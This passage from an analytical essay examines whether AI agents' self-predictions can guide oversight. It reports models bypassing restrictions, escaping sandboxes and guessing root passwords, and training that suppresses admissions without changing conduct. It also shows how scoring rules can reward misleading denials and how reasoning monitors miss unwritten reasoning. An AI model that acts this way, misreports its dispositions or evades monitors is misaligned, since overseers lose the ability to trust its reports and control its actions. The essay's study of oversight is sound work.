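Vaugrante and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe themselves as misaligned without examining their own conduct. A model that openly calls itself harmful also does the opposite of one that hides its intentions to get permission. The researchers accept that self-ratings are reliable only to the extent that a model has an incentive to answer truthfully, and their models had no incentive to lie.

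### How models judge their own actions

A model can give false reassurance without intending to deceive. In 2025, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* compared how ten models judged the same actions when they believed they had just taken them and when another model had. After being made to click a phishing link, models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

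*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) traced this effect to where the code appears in the conversation. Models rated code more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn, especially if the code didn't work. Telling a model that it had written the code hardly changed its rating. Ratings made in a fresh conversation separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. In one setting, the bias made models five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

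In the coding tests, the effect mostly disappeared when a model rated code that another model had written. A developer who tests a model on a fixed set of examples would therefore overestimate how well it monitors itself. A record on harmless questions has a similar problem, since both tests leave out the circumstances that distort the answer.

These experiments concern ratings of actions, but on Friday the agent has not yet acted. The overseer still has reason to put her questions to a fresh session, especially if she wants to check on the job partway through. Khullar and colleagues also stress that the failure appeared in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. If the agent wrongly assures her that a command was safe, that alone doesn't show that it meant to mislead her.

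### What an admission is worth

In theory, admissions are more credible than denials. A harmless agent that wants to run unattended gains nothing by claiming that it would use the password. Wolitzky similarly argues that a sender who wants to seem better than it is can credibly confess to being the worst type.

However, language models also make admissions that no strategy explains. When Prasanna and colleagues used their most direct prompt to ask an ordinary Llama model about its goals, it often made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting the fictional company named as its developer. By chance, its answers partly matched two of the hidden behaviours on the researchers' list, one 9% of the time and the other 6.5%. If harmless models falsely admit a behaviour 9% of the time and dangerous ones truthfully admit it 22% of the time, an admission raises the probability that a model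 is dangerous from 5% to only 11%. If the false-admission rate were 1.5%, the probability would rise to 44%.

The wording of a question can encourage such inventions. The adapters that produced the task-specific reports were trained on answers that began with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual". An overseer who asks "When you bypass a restriction, what do you usually do next?" likewise assumes that the model bypasses restrictions, which is what she wants to find out. Pressing harder may produce more true admissions, but it can also produce more false ones.

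She can estimate how suggestible her agent is by asking, in the same leading way, about things that tests have shown it doesn't do. If it admits to three out of ten, its false-admission rate is roughly 30%. Even if every dangerous agent admitted the truth, an admission about the password would then have a likelihood ratio of only 3.3 and would raise her estimate to only about 15%. She can also ask whether the agent would instead stop and leave a note. If it agrees with both descriptions, it has probably just followed her wording.

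An admission deserves more weight if it includes a detail that she can check and did not supply herself. For example, the agent might say that it searches scripts for passwords whenever a copy fails, and its old logs might show it doing so. The logs would then be better evidence than the admission, but she might never have checked them without it.

### Counting admissions and discounting denials

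These findings suggest a simple rule for overseers: count admissions and ignore denials. The rule isn't strictly consistent, because if an admission would raise an overseer's estimate, a denial has to lower it at least slightly. But when the change is as small as in the original example, ignoring it matters only if her estimate is near her threshold for supervision.

A more serious objection is that some denials are informative. In Gondil's experiment, models' predictions that they would refuse were often informative, but those models had seen the exact request and had nothing to gain from a wrong prediction. The rule should therefore apply mainly when the answer could get the agent a permission, or when the agent has little basis for predicting what it will do.

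The rule can also penalise candour. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents, and one admits that it might use the password while the other denies it. If only the admission counts, the company will choose the agent that denied it, which may be just as dangerous. Developers would then have a reason to train their agents to deny such behaviour, and AuditBench shows that this training can suppress confessions without removing the behaviour. The company would do better to remove the password from the script or supervise the job than to switch to a less candid agent.

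The rule is still a sensible default, because mistakes about denials affect far more decisions. Suppose that dangerous and harmless agents both admit 1% of the time, so their answers don't help tell them apart, but the overseer still acts on the original figures. If she starts at 3%, she mistakenly supervises the one agent in a hundred that admits it would bypass the restriction, which adds about 0.02 to her expected loss per agent. If she starts at 5%, she mistakenly fails to supervise the 99 that deny it, which adds about 0.25.

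### Measuring the missing rate

To settle whether models would misreport, researchers would have to measure how often models deny that they would misbehave when they know they would and stand to gain from hiding it. Prasanna and colleagues report that no model that researchers have built so far reliably evades audits through strategic reasoning.

Researchers could try to create such models by rewarding them for finishing jobs even when they use forbidden shortcuts, without training what they say about this behaviour. They would first confirm that each model takes the shortcut when it can. They would then question the model about its behaviour, telling it in one condition that its answer decides whether it runs unattended and in the other that the level of supervision is already fixed. They would also ask harmless models the same questions to measure the rate of false admissions.

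Denials that come from ignorance or habit should be about as common in both conditions. If only the dangerous models, and not the harmless ones, denied more often when the permission was at stake, the most likely explanation would be deliberate misreporting.

The experiment would need many separately trained models, because repeated answers from one model are not independent. If each dangerous model had a 10% chance of being one that admits it, a group of 14 would contain no such model about 23% of the time. Researchers would need 29 models to bring that chance below 5%.

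If denials rose, that would be a strong reason to ignore them in permission decisions. Equal denial rates would be harder to interpret, because a model that suspected a test might give the same denial in both conditions.

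## Whether asking or training changes the behaviour being predicted

The third disagreement about self-predictions is over how much predicting a decision affects it. An agent that predicts what it will do with a password also decides what to do with it, so the prediction could influence the decision. If the effect is large, an overseer who trains an agent to describe itself may change how it behaves, and rewarding accuracy may produce inaccurate answers.

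An answer given in one session can't affect another session unless something carries it over. The overseer might paste the answer into the agent's instructions, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' answers matched their behaviour better when both were in the same conversation. She might also remove the password after hearing "I might use it", making a sound prediction turn out false. A developer might train the model on its answers. Blandfort and Pawar assume that asking does not influence behaviour, but note that survey researchers have described a "mere-measurement effect", in which asking people about an action changes whether they do it. The assumption is reasonable when the two sessions share nothing, but training changes the model in every session.

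### Training models on their own records

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own behaviour. They wanted a tendency that nobody could guess from general knowledge of AI systems, so they chose each model's habit of saying "yes". Their questions covered 151 categories of behaviour, and answering "yes" endorsed the behaviour in some questions but rejected it in others. If a model endorses seeking power 60% of the time when "yes" is the endorsing answer and 40% when "no" is, the gap between the two rates is 20 points. These gaps hardly correlate between models.

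In the main version of the training, a model saw a few sample questions and learned to state how many of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The researchers then tested it on 40 categories they had kept out of the training.

| Model | Correlation with its own gaps before training | After training, with its new gaps | After training, with its old gaps | Change in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
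| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

Training made all four models better at predicting themselves, but it also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training, and they give Llama as the main example. Their figures suggest Qwen is a better example, since its predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour, while Llama's matched its new behaviour more closely. They also say that predictions came closer to the training data when behaviour changed less, yet DeepSeek changed least and had the lowest correlation. The experiment clearly shows that training changes behaviour, but not how much that change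 harms the predictions.

Suppose the weekend agent bypassed restrictions in 10% of its past blocked jobs, and training it to say "10%" raises the rate to 15%. Its answer is then accurate only for the version before training, so the overseer has to measure the behaviour again. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tried to prevent this by repeatedly pulling the assistant back towards its original behaviour, so that the observer's descriptions would still match it.

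The improvement was also narrow. On the evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the other three models. When the researchers trained models only on how they differed from a typical model, the gain rose to 0.40 for Gemma and disappeared for DeepSeek. Neither kind of training consistently improved predictions about exam accuracy or sycophancy.

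A third kind of training copied the method of Binder and colleagues, in which a model learns to predict features of its next reply. Llama's accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its predicted and measured behaviour rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. An agent could therefore become very good at predicting features of its next reply without getting better at predicting how often it bypasses restrictions.

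### Why rewarding accuracy can fail

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities score best. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption it traces to a 1956 paper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made.

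Suppose the agent's prediction stays in its notes during the job, and stating a higher probability makes it more likely to use the password. Suppose also that when it states a probability *p*, its true bypass rate is 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The prediction then matches the true rate only when *p* is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected Brier loss for a true rate *q* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). In this example it reduces to 0.2 + 0.1*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 0.

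| Stated probability | True bypass rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The agent gets its best score by saying "never" and then bypassing the restriction 20% of the time. Saying 0% adds 0.04 to its penalty because the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. But it also lowers the bypass rate from 40% to 20%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces the penalty by 0.08. The agent bypasses the restriction less often than it would have after an accurate forecast, but if the overseer believes the answer, she leaves the agent unsupervised despite a 20% risk of a bypass.

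A much weaker influence can have the same effect when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 0.05 + 0.1*p*, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.8*p*², which is again lowest when the report is 0. The actual risk is then 5%, just above the overseer's 4.8% threshold for supervision.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also used the Brier score to simulate yes-or-no events in which the forecast's influence on the event grew in proportion to the stated probability. For influences up to the strength in the first example, the largest error was half the slope, so a slope of 0.5 allowed an error of 25 percentage points. They assume a forecaster that knows exactly how its prediction affects the event and seeks the best possible score. A language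 model may do neither, so the size of these errors warns of what training could reward but doesn't estimate how wrong current models are.

A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit, some rule brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but the penalties are very uneven. With their formula, keeping the error within one percentage point at a slope of 0.5 means penalising a small misstatement near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same misstatement near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as bypassing the restriction, stopping or asking for help, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily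 small.

Another remedy is to treat the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast. In the first example, a developer could start with an agent that predicts a bypass rate of 0% and measure a rate of 20%. If she trained it to predict 20%, the rate would rise to 30%, and if she then trained it to predict 30%, the rate would rise to 35%. Further rounds would approach the fixed point of 40%, and the agent would not gain by shifting the outcome in any round. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round of a similar process, so their results don't show whether repeated rounds would settle.

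There may be more than one fixed point, meaning a prediction that is accurate once published. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts get the same expected Brier score, even though publishing the 90% forecast helps cause the run.

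### An agent that can do as it said

An agent that remembers its prediction and fully controls the outcome can always get a perfect score. Suppose it would otherwise bypass restrictions in 30% of blocked jobs. If it predicts 30% and doesn't change its behaviour, its expected loss is 0.21. It can reduce this to zero by predicting "never" and never bypassing them, or by predicting "always" and always bypassing them. A reward for accuracy alone is the same in both cases.

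The overseer should welcome this kind of predictability when the agent predicts something she approves of and then sticks to it under pressure. If it stops at a locked folder because it said it would, she has what she wanted, even if its answer was never a forecast. But wanting to be right can also cause harm. An agent that predicted it would finish by Sunday might skip checking that the copied files are intact, and one that predicted it would not need help might fail to ask for it. The prediction also covers only the events she named, so an agent that keeps its word about the administrator's password might still get into the folder through a backup account. A developer who wants safe conduct has to reward that conduct directly, as well as rewarding accurate predictions.

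### Deciding and predicting

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still making a choice can assign probabilities to the options. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that such probabilities are useless for making the choice. Suppose an AI agent would rather stop than bypass a restriction, and someone offers it a bet that pays 100 if it stops. The agent can make sure it wins by stopping, so it should be willing to pay any price up to 100 for the bet. If that price measures its probability of stopping, that probability is 1. The agent then no longer sees bypassing as a real possibility, so it has nothing left to decide.

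In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues that the thesis is false and that probabilities for one's own options can be rational and useful. One of his arguments, quoted in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), is that people making a choice usually have better evidence about the outcome than onlookers do, because they also know their own will. It would therefore be strange if only the onlookers could assign it a probability. Liu and Price reply by comparing deliberation to an airport arrivals board that shows no time while its flaps are turning. Someone still deciding what to do may have no current probability for their choice, even though other people have one.

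The overseer doesn't need to resolve this dispute. Levi accepts that people may assign probabilities to their own actions when they are not deliberating about them. On Friday the agent is not choosing among Saturday's commands, so neither side gives it a reason to withhold a probability. But the overseer's question may prompt the agent to decide on the spot. The answer "I would not" then expresses a decision made on Friday, which is evidence about Saturday only if the agent still holds to it that day.

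In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions and is thinking of running a marathon. Vavova argues that this person would be wrong to treat her own perseverance like a lottery, because it is up to her. A bookmaker taking bets on the race should use the 30%. The overseer is in the bookmaker's position, so she should weigh an agent's commitment by how often the agent has kept similar commitments in new sessions, and a forecast by how accurate similar forecasts have been.

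An overseer can ask an agent what it intends to do if a restriction blocks it, and then ask separately in how many of 100 such jobs it would depart from that intention. A person who answered the second question with a high number might seem irresponsible. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who predicts that he will gamble away a windfall, as if his conduct were not up to him. But an overseer can use a prediction like this more than a resolution. Vavova notes that smokers who know how often people fail to quit can arrange support in advance. Similarly, if an agent predicts that it is more likely to break its intention when a password is in view, the overseer has a reason to remove the password.

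### When an admission costs a model its release

A developer's response to admissions can also make later answers less informative. In the original example, 100 of 2,000 agents would bypass the restriction. Ten of those 100 say they would, and so do 19 of the harmless agents. Suppose the 2,000 agents are candidate versions of one product, and the developer asks each one before release whether it would bypass the restriction.

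| What the developer does with the 29 that admit it | Versions left | Would bypass the restriction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 1,971 | 90 | 4.6% |
| Trains them to deny it, without changing their conduct | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% |
| Trains them until their conduct is safe | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |

Every remaining version answers that it would not bypass the restriction, assuming the safe ones in the last row do too, so a customer who asks again learns nothing. The developer has already used whatever information the answers contained. In the second row, that information is lost. A customer who applied the original likelihood ratio would estimate the risk at 4.6% and leave the agent unsupervised, although the true risk of 5.0% is above her threshold.

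A developer can unintentionally improve a model's answers about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. For example, the developer might compare several versions on a safety questionnaire and release the one with the best answers. If a model predicts that it will behave badly, the developer has good reason to fix the behaviour, but retraining the answer is easier. Only tests of the model's behaviour can show which of the two the training changed.

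A trained denial may also be hard to undo. Blandfort and Pawar attribute models' constant denial that they would use a forbidden tool to safety training, and report that it persisted through every round of fine-tuning on the models' own records. Their detailed results show one exception. After training on rates, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its use of the tool rose from 0 to 0.35. The results are evidence that safety training can make an answer hard to change, but they don't show that any developer has selected models for their denials.

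### Measuring the effects

To measure the effect of asking, researchers could randomly assign similar jobs to agents they had questioned and agents they had not. If unquestioned agents bypassed restrictions in 5% of jobs, researchers would need about 1,500 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%. They could also vary the prediction left in an agent's notes. If agents with a recorded prediction of 10% bypassed restrictions 25% of the time, and those with a recorded prediction of 40% did so 40% of the time, the bypass rate would rise by half a percentage point for each point added to the prediction, a slope of 0.5, as in the worked example. A slope close to zero would remove most of the concern about scoring rules.

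Measuring the effect of training requires a comparison with models given the same amount of fine-tuning on another model's records. Any fine-tuning can shift behaviour, and this comparison would separate that general shift from the effect of a model learning about itself. Repeating the measurement and training several times would show whether the shifts shrink. The tests should include long agent jobs, because Blandfort and Pawar trained their models on answers to short questions.

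An outside auditor could check whether training selects against admissions by giving each successive version of a model the same questions and staged jobs before and after its safety training. If admissions became rarer while the bypass rate stayed the same, the training would have changed the model's answers but not its conduct. The auditor would have to keep some of the questions and jobs secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model on them too.

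## How self-predictions can enter a risk assessment

Experiments like these take months, but the overseer has to finish her risk assessment by Friday. The assessment must include an estimate of how likely the agent is to bypass a restriction, the evidence for that estimate, and a decision about supervision. She has to decide which of these the agent's prediction of its own behaviour may influence.

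### What developers rely on now

AI developers publish system cards, which describe the tests run on one model, and some also publish risk reports, in which they argue for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the methods behind its alignment assessment, including behavioural tests, measurements of the model's internals, a review of training transcripts, monitoring of internal use and tests by outside partners. The list does not include the model's predictions of its own behaviour, and the card's key findings give those predictions no numerical weight.

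The card includes a model's opinion of the assessment. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than the one being assessed, access to many internal discussions and asked whether a near-final draft misrepresented or left out anything important. It replied that the draft was broadly accurate, but that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming (behaving so as to score well in training). Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. This was closer to auditing a document than to self-prediction, because Mythos Preview was reviewing a text about another model and staff could check its criticisms against the same discussions.

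Anthropic repeated the exercise for its August 2026 risk report with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model first declared its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It then criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic called its criticisms fair. The company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of observed model behaviour, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

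Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, one of which is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It supports that claim with the alignment assessment, deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and experience with earlier models, which is a kind of outside forecast. Most of the main claims use verbal grades such as "low" or "very unlikely", and a model's denial that lowers the estimated risk from 5% to 4.6% would hardly change such a grade.

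Anthropic does ask its models about themselves for other purposes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses self-reports as evidence about the model's welfare and includes a self-assessment in a section on impressions of the model's character. To assess the risk of damage to internal systems, the company arranged a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version widely.

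Anthropic had more reason to look beyond tests with Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, because it more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. The company says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research on the model's internals as the other evidence Anthropic draws on, and does not list self-prediction either.

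It is less clear whether other developers use self-predictions. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes automated tests and expert reviews at OpenAI, and automated tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) at Google DeepMind. The article doesn't mention self-predictions, but it is too general to show that neither company uses them.

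Anthropic has recorded some conduct that resembles what the overseer fears. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Monitoring of Opus 4.8 found attempts to get around a network proxy in less than 0.01% of completions, and an early version once tried to guess a system's root password. In one of the proxy cases, the model reasoned that "this is getting into evasion territory" but went ahead, treating the proxy as a misconfigured obstacle to a legitimate task. A model that reasons this way could sincerely deny that it would bypass a security restriction, because it would not classify its action as a bypass.

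### Four uses for the answer

The overseer could use a self-prediction to choose what to test, to justify looking more closely, to replace a test she can't run, or to justify supervising less. The harm from a wrong prediction rises steeply from the first use to the last. The table shows how the three views of self-predictions apply to each use.

| Use | If models have privileged access | If answers are general forecasts | If only trained and checked reports count |
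|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Ask the agent | Ask about capable agents in general | Allowed, since the test checks the answer |
| Prompting closer scrutiny | Allowed | Allowed, for generic warnings too | Only as a reason to check other evidence |
| Filling a gap | Allowed, with a measured weight | Use a generic report or a similar model's record | Only after checks on comparable conduct |
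| Justifying less supervision | Only if the weight holds when permission is at stake | Not allowed | Only after checks with permission at stake |

**Choosing what to test.** If an overseer has time for twenty staged runs but can think of fifty ways in which a restriction might block the job, she can ask the agent which ones to test. If it picks the wrong ones, she wastes some of the runs. She only needs a ranking, so she can ask the agent to compare situations instead of estimating a rate for each. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models in which of two described situations they would be more likely to misbehave, the answers had an average correlation of +0.22 with behaviour, compared with +0.04 for direct questions. On the evaluation with a forbidden tool, where models answered direct questions only with denials, the correlation for comparisons was +0.21. This is weak evidence, but using it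 is better than picking situations at random.

An evaluator who uses an agent's predictions of its own behaviour to choose test runs should not let them remove a situation from her list entirely. A deceptive agent could steer her away from a problem deliberately, and one that predicts its own behaviour poorly could do so by accident. If she chooses fifteen of the runs using the predictions and five at random, comparing the two groups also gives her some indication of whether the predictions helped.

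**Prompting closer scrutiny.** An admission can lead the overseer to supervise a job she would otherwise have left alone. With the earlier numbers and a starting risk of 3%, 60 of 2,000 agents are dangerous and six of them admit it. Supervising those six avoids a loss of 600. About 19 harmless agents make the same admission, and supervising them adds a loss of about 97. Supervising every agent that makes the admission therefore reduces the total loss, even though about three quarters of the admissions are false.

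Instead of a person watching all weekend, an automated monitor could read the agent's reasoning during the job and pause the job if the agent starts to argue that a restriction doesn't apply. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later behaviour very accurately, which supports this approach. With this monitor in place, the agent's answer on Friday would mainly help in deciding what the monitor should look for. The monitor would miss any reasoning the agent doesn't write down, and Anthropic found signs of unwritten reasoning about graders in a small share of training episodes.

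An assessor may use an agent's self-prediction to fill a gap where testing is impossible. The danger is that readers will mistake the agent's number for a measurement, and nobody will discover the error until something goes wrong. The record of a similar model is a better substitute, but Anthropic's sandbox tests show that its value depends heavily on which model is treated as similar. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox.

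| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A forecast for Mythos 5.2 based on the record of its direct predecessor, Mythos 5.1, would have been nearly seven times too high. One based on the record of Opus 5.5 would have been almost exactly right. An overseer with only these two records should enter a range of 3% to 21% and say that it is this wide because of the lack of a test. A prediction of 0% from the agent doesn't narrow the range unless someone has shown that such predictions distinguish models like Mythos 5.1 from models like Mythos 5.2.

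**Justifying less supervision.** In the weekend example, the loss from a wrong denial is 100, twenty times the loss from needless supervision. At a starting risk of 5%, even a denial that is very weak evidence changes the decision, as calculated earlier, but this is unusual. At a starting risk of 10%, the denial would need a likelihood ratio below 0.45 to bring the risk under the threshold. If 99% of harmless agents deny that they would bypass a restriction, the denial meets that requirement only if fewer than about 45% of dangerous agents also deny it. An agent also has the most reason to misreport when its denial could reduce supervision.

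For each new model, Anthropic updates its alignment argument by listing what has changed since the last one. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this format but fears that assessors will dismiss each small change and rely on old arguments for too long. Self-predictions could make this worse. If five successive versions of a model all denied that they would bypass a restriction, assessors might count each denial as new evidence, although similar training could have produced all five.

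### The price of a denial in test runs

An agent's prediction that it won't misbehave saves the overseer work only if it replaces other evidence she would have gathered. She can therefore measure its value by the number of clean runs (staged tests in which the agent behaves well) it replaces.

Suppose that a dangerous model misbehaves in a fixed share *r* of staged runs and a harmless model never does. A clean run then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *r*, and *n* independent clean runs have a ratio of (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The number of clean runs that equals a denial with a likelihood ratio of 0.91 is:

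n = ln(0.91) / ln(1 − r)

| How often a dangerous model misbehaves in a run | Likelihood ratio of one clean run | Clean runs worth as much as one denial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 94 |

These numbers are illustrative. If one staged run takes three hours of staff time, the denial gives as much evidence as about an hour and a quarter of testing at a misbehaviour rate of 20%, and about fourteen hours at 2%. In the 20% case, a single clean run would lower the overseer's estimate from 5% to 4.0%, more than the denial would, so she would do better to run one locked-folder test than to ask the model.

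The table gives a denial the same likelihood ratio, 0.91, in every row, though there is little reason to expect the ratio to be the same for rare and frequent misconduct. With the ratio fixed, self-predictions look most valuable for rare misconduct, which also takes the most runs to test for. The ratio depends on how often dangerous models deny that they will misbehave, and the overseer can count denials only among the dangerous models she has caught. To have a 95% chance of catching a model at least once, she needs 14 runs if it misbehaves in 20% of them and 149 if it misbehaves in 2%. The models she catches will therefore mostly be ones that misbehave often.

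Models that rarely misbehave may well be more likely to deny that they would, even if they are honest and well informed. If a model would bypass a restriction in 2% of runs and must answer yes or no, "I would not" is the more accurate answer. If every such model gives that answer, and harmless models do too, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the denial is no evidence that a model is harmless and can't replace any test runs.

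Even an unbiased count leaves a wide range of plausible denial rates. In the earlier example, the confidence interval for the denial rate among dangerous agents ran from about 70% to 97%. At a misbehaviour rate of 2%, a denial would be worth 17 clean runs if the denial rate were 70%, and one clean run if it were 97%.

Evaluation awareness can also make a denial look more valuable relative to clean runs. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 20% of real jobs but recognises nine out of ten staged runs and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 2% of staged runs, so each clean run is weaker evidence of safety, and the same denial is equivalent to 4.7 clean runs instead of 0.4. The model might also recognise the overseer's question as a test. The clean runs and the denial would then have a common cause, and the overseer couldn't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

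If an overseer finds that a model's denial provides as much evidence as dozens of test runs, she should first check whether her tests are any good. She could learn more from making the staged server more realistic, or from replaying a real log up to the point where a restriction blocked an earlier agent, than from any answer the model gives.

### Asking, recording and scoring

However the overseer uses the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, she can collect it in a way that lets her check later how informative it was. She should write down her outside forecast, based on how earlier agents behaved, before she asks the agent anything. If she hears "I would not" first, she may lower her own estimate and then count the denial a second time. Suppose the logs of earlier agents contain 80 jobs in which a restriction blocked the work, and the agent bypassed the restriction in 4 of them. Her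 outside forecast is then 5%.

She should also write down what each possible answer would change. thezvi asks what results on Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity tests would have led the company to a different conclusion, and the same question applies here. For the weekend job, her rule might be to remove the password and supervise after an admission, and to change nothing after a denial. If she can't think of an answer that would change her plans, she can skip asking the model.

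Next she asks about capable agents in general and about the agent itself, in separate sessions so that one answer doesn't influence the other. She gives both sessions the same material, ideally a real log with the error message and the script in it. The generic question should name no particular model, because Blandfort and Pawar found that on the forbidden-tool evaluation, first-person questions about any named model produced constant denial, while questions about unnamed agents produced graded answers.

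Repeating a question would add little, since the models in that study gave much the same predictions each time. Rewording it is more useful. One version can name the act ("bypass a security restriction"), another can show only the log and ask what happens next, and a third can ask the agent which of two situations is more likely. Refusals to answer should be recorded separately from denials. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question about its record on the forbidden-tool evaluation when written reasoning was turned off, but answered it when reasoning was turned on. Counting that refusal as a denial would have treated an effect of the reasoning setting as evidence of the model's disposition.

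Her entry for Friday might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outside forecast | 5% (4 bypasses in 80 blocked jobs) |
| Capable agents in general, shown the log | 12 in 100 |
| The agent itself, shown the log | 6 in 100 |
| The agent itself, asked about "bypassing a security restriction" | 0 in 100 |
| Decision | Supervise; estimate unchanged |
| To fill in on Monday | Did a restriction block the job? Did the agent try to bypass it? |

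The agent must not be able to read this record. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review the Opus 4.8 assessment, the model first found material about its own review of the previous card and wrote a very similar review. Anthropic then told it to avoid earlier reviews. A weekend agent with access to the company's files could similarly copy last month's prediction, and the overseer would mistake the repetition for consistency.

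On Monday, she can score the forecast only if a restriction blocked the job, because she asked what the agent would do in that case. She should count attempts as well as successes, since a supervisor may have stopped the agent before it succeeded. If she removed the password after asking, she has to note that, because the agent then faced a different situation from the one she had asked about.

Progress will be slow with one agent. If restrictions block one weekend in four, a year of weekly jobs gives thirteen forecasts to score and, at a 5% bypass rate, probably no more than one bypass. A company running a hundred such jobs every weekend would get about 1,300 forecasts and 65 bypasses a year, enough to test whether adding the agent's answers to the outside forecast improves the Brier score on jobs not used to set the weights. But if all the jobs use the same model, the record shows how well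 that model distinguishes risky jobs from safe ones, not whether a denial distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. The record may also be a poor guide to the next version, because conduct can change quickly, as the drop from 21% to 3.1% between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 shows.

Psychiatrists have faced a similar problem for longer. Skeem and colleagues (2013) studied psychiatric patients' predictions of their own violence. A patient who wants to go home has a reason to deny being dangerous, as an agent might when a permission is at stake, and clinicians can likewise compare the answer with other records. But a patient is the same person after leaving hospital and can remember past fights and what led to them, while the weekend agent has no such memories. Clinicians can also follow many different patients, whereas two thousand copies of one model are closer to a single patient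 interviewed two thousand times. A weight estimated from patients' predictions would therefore give the overseer a reason to test self-forecasts, but she could not apply it to her agent.
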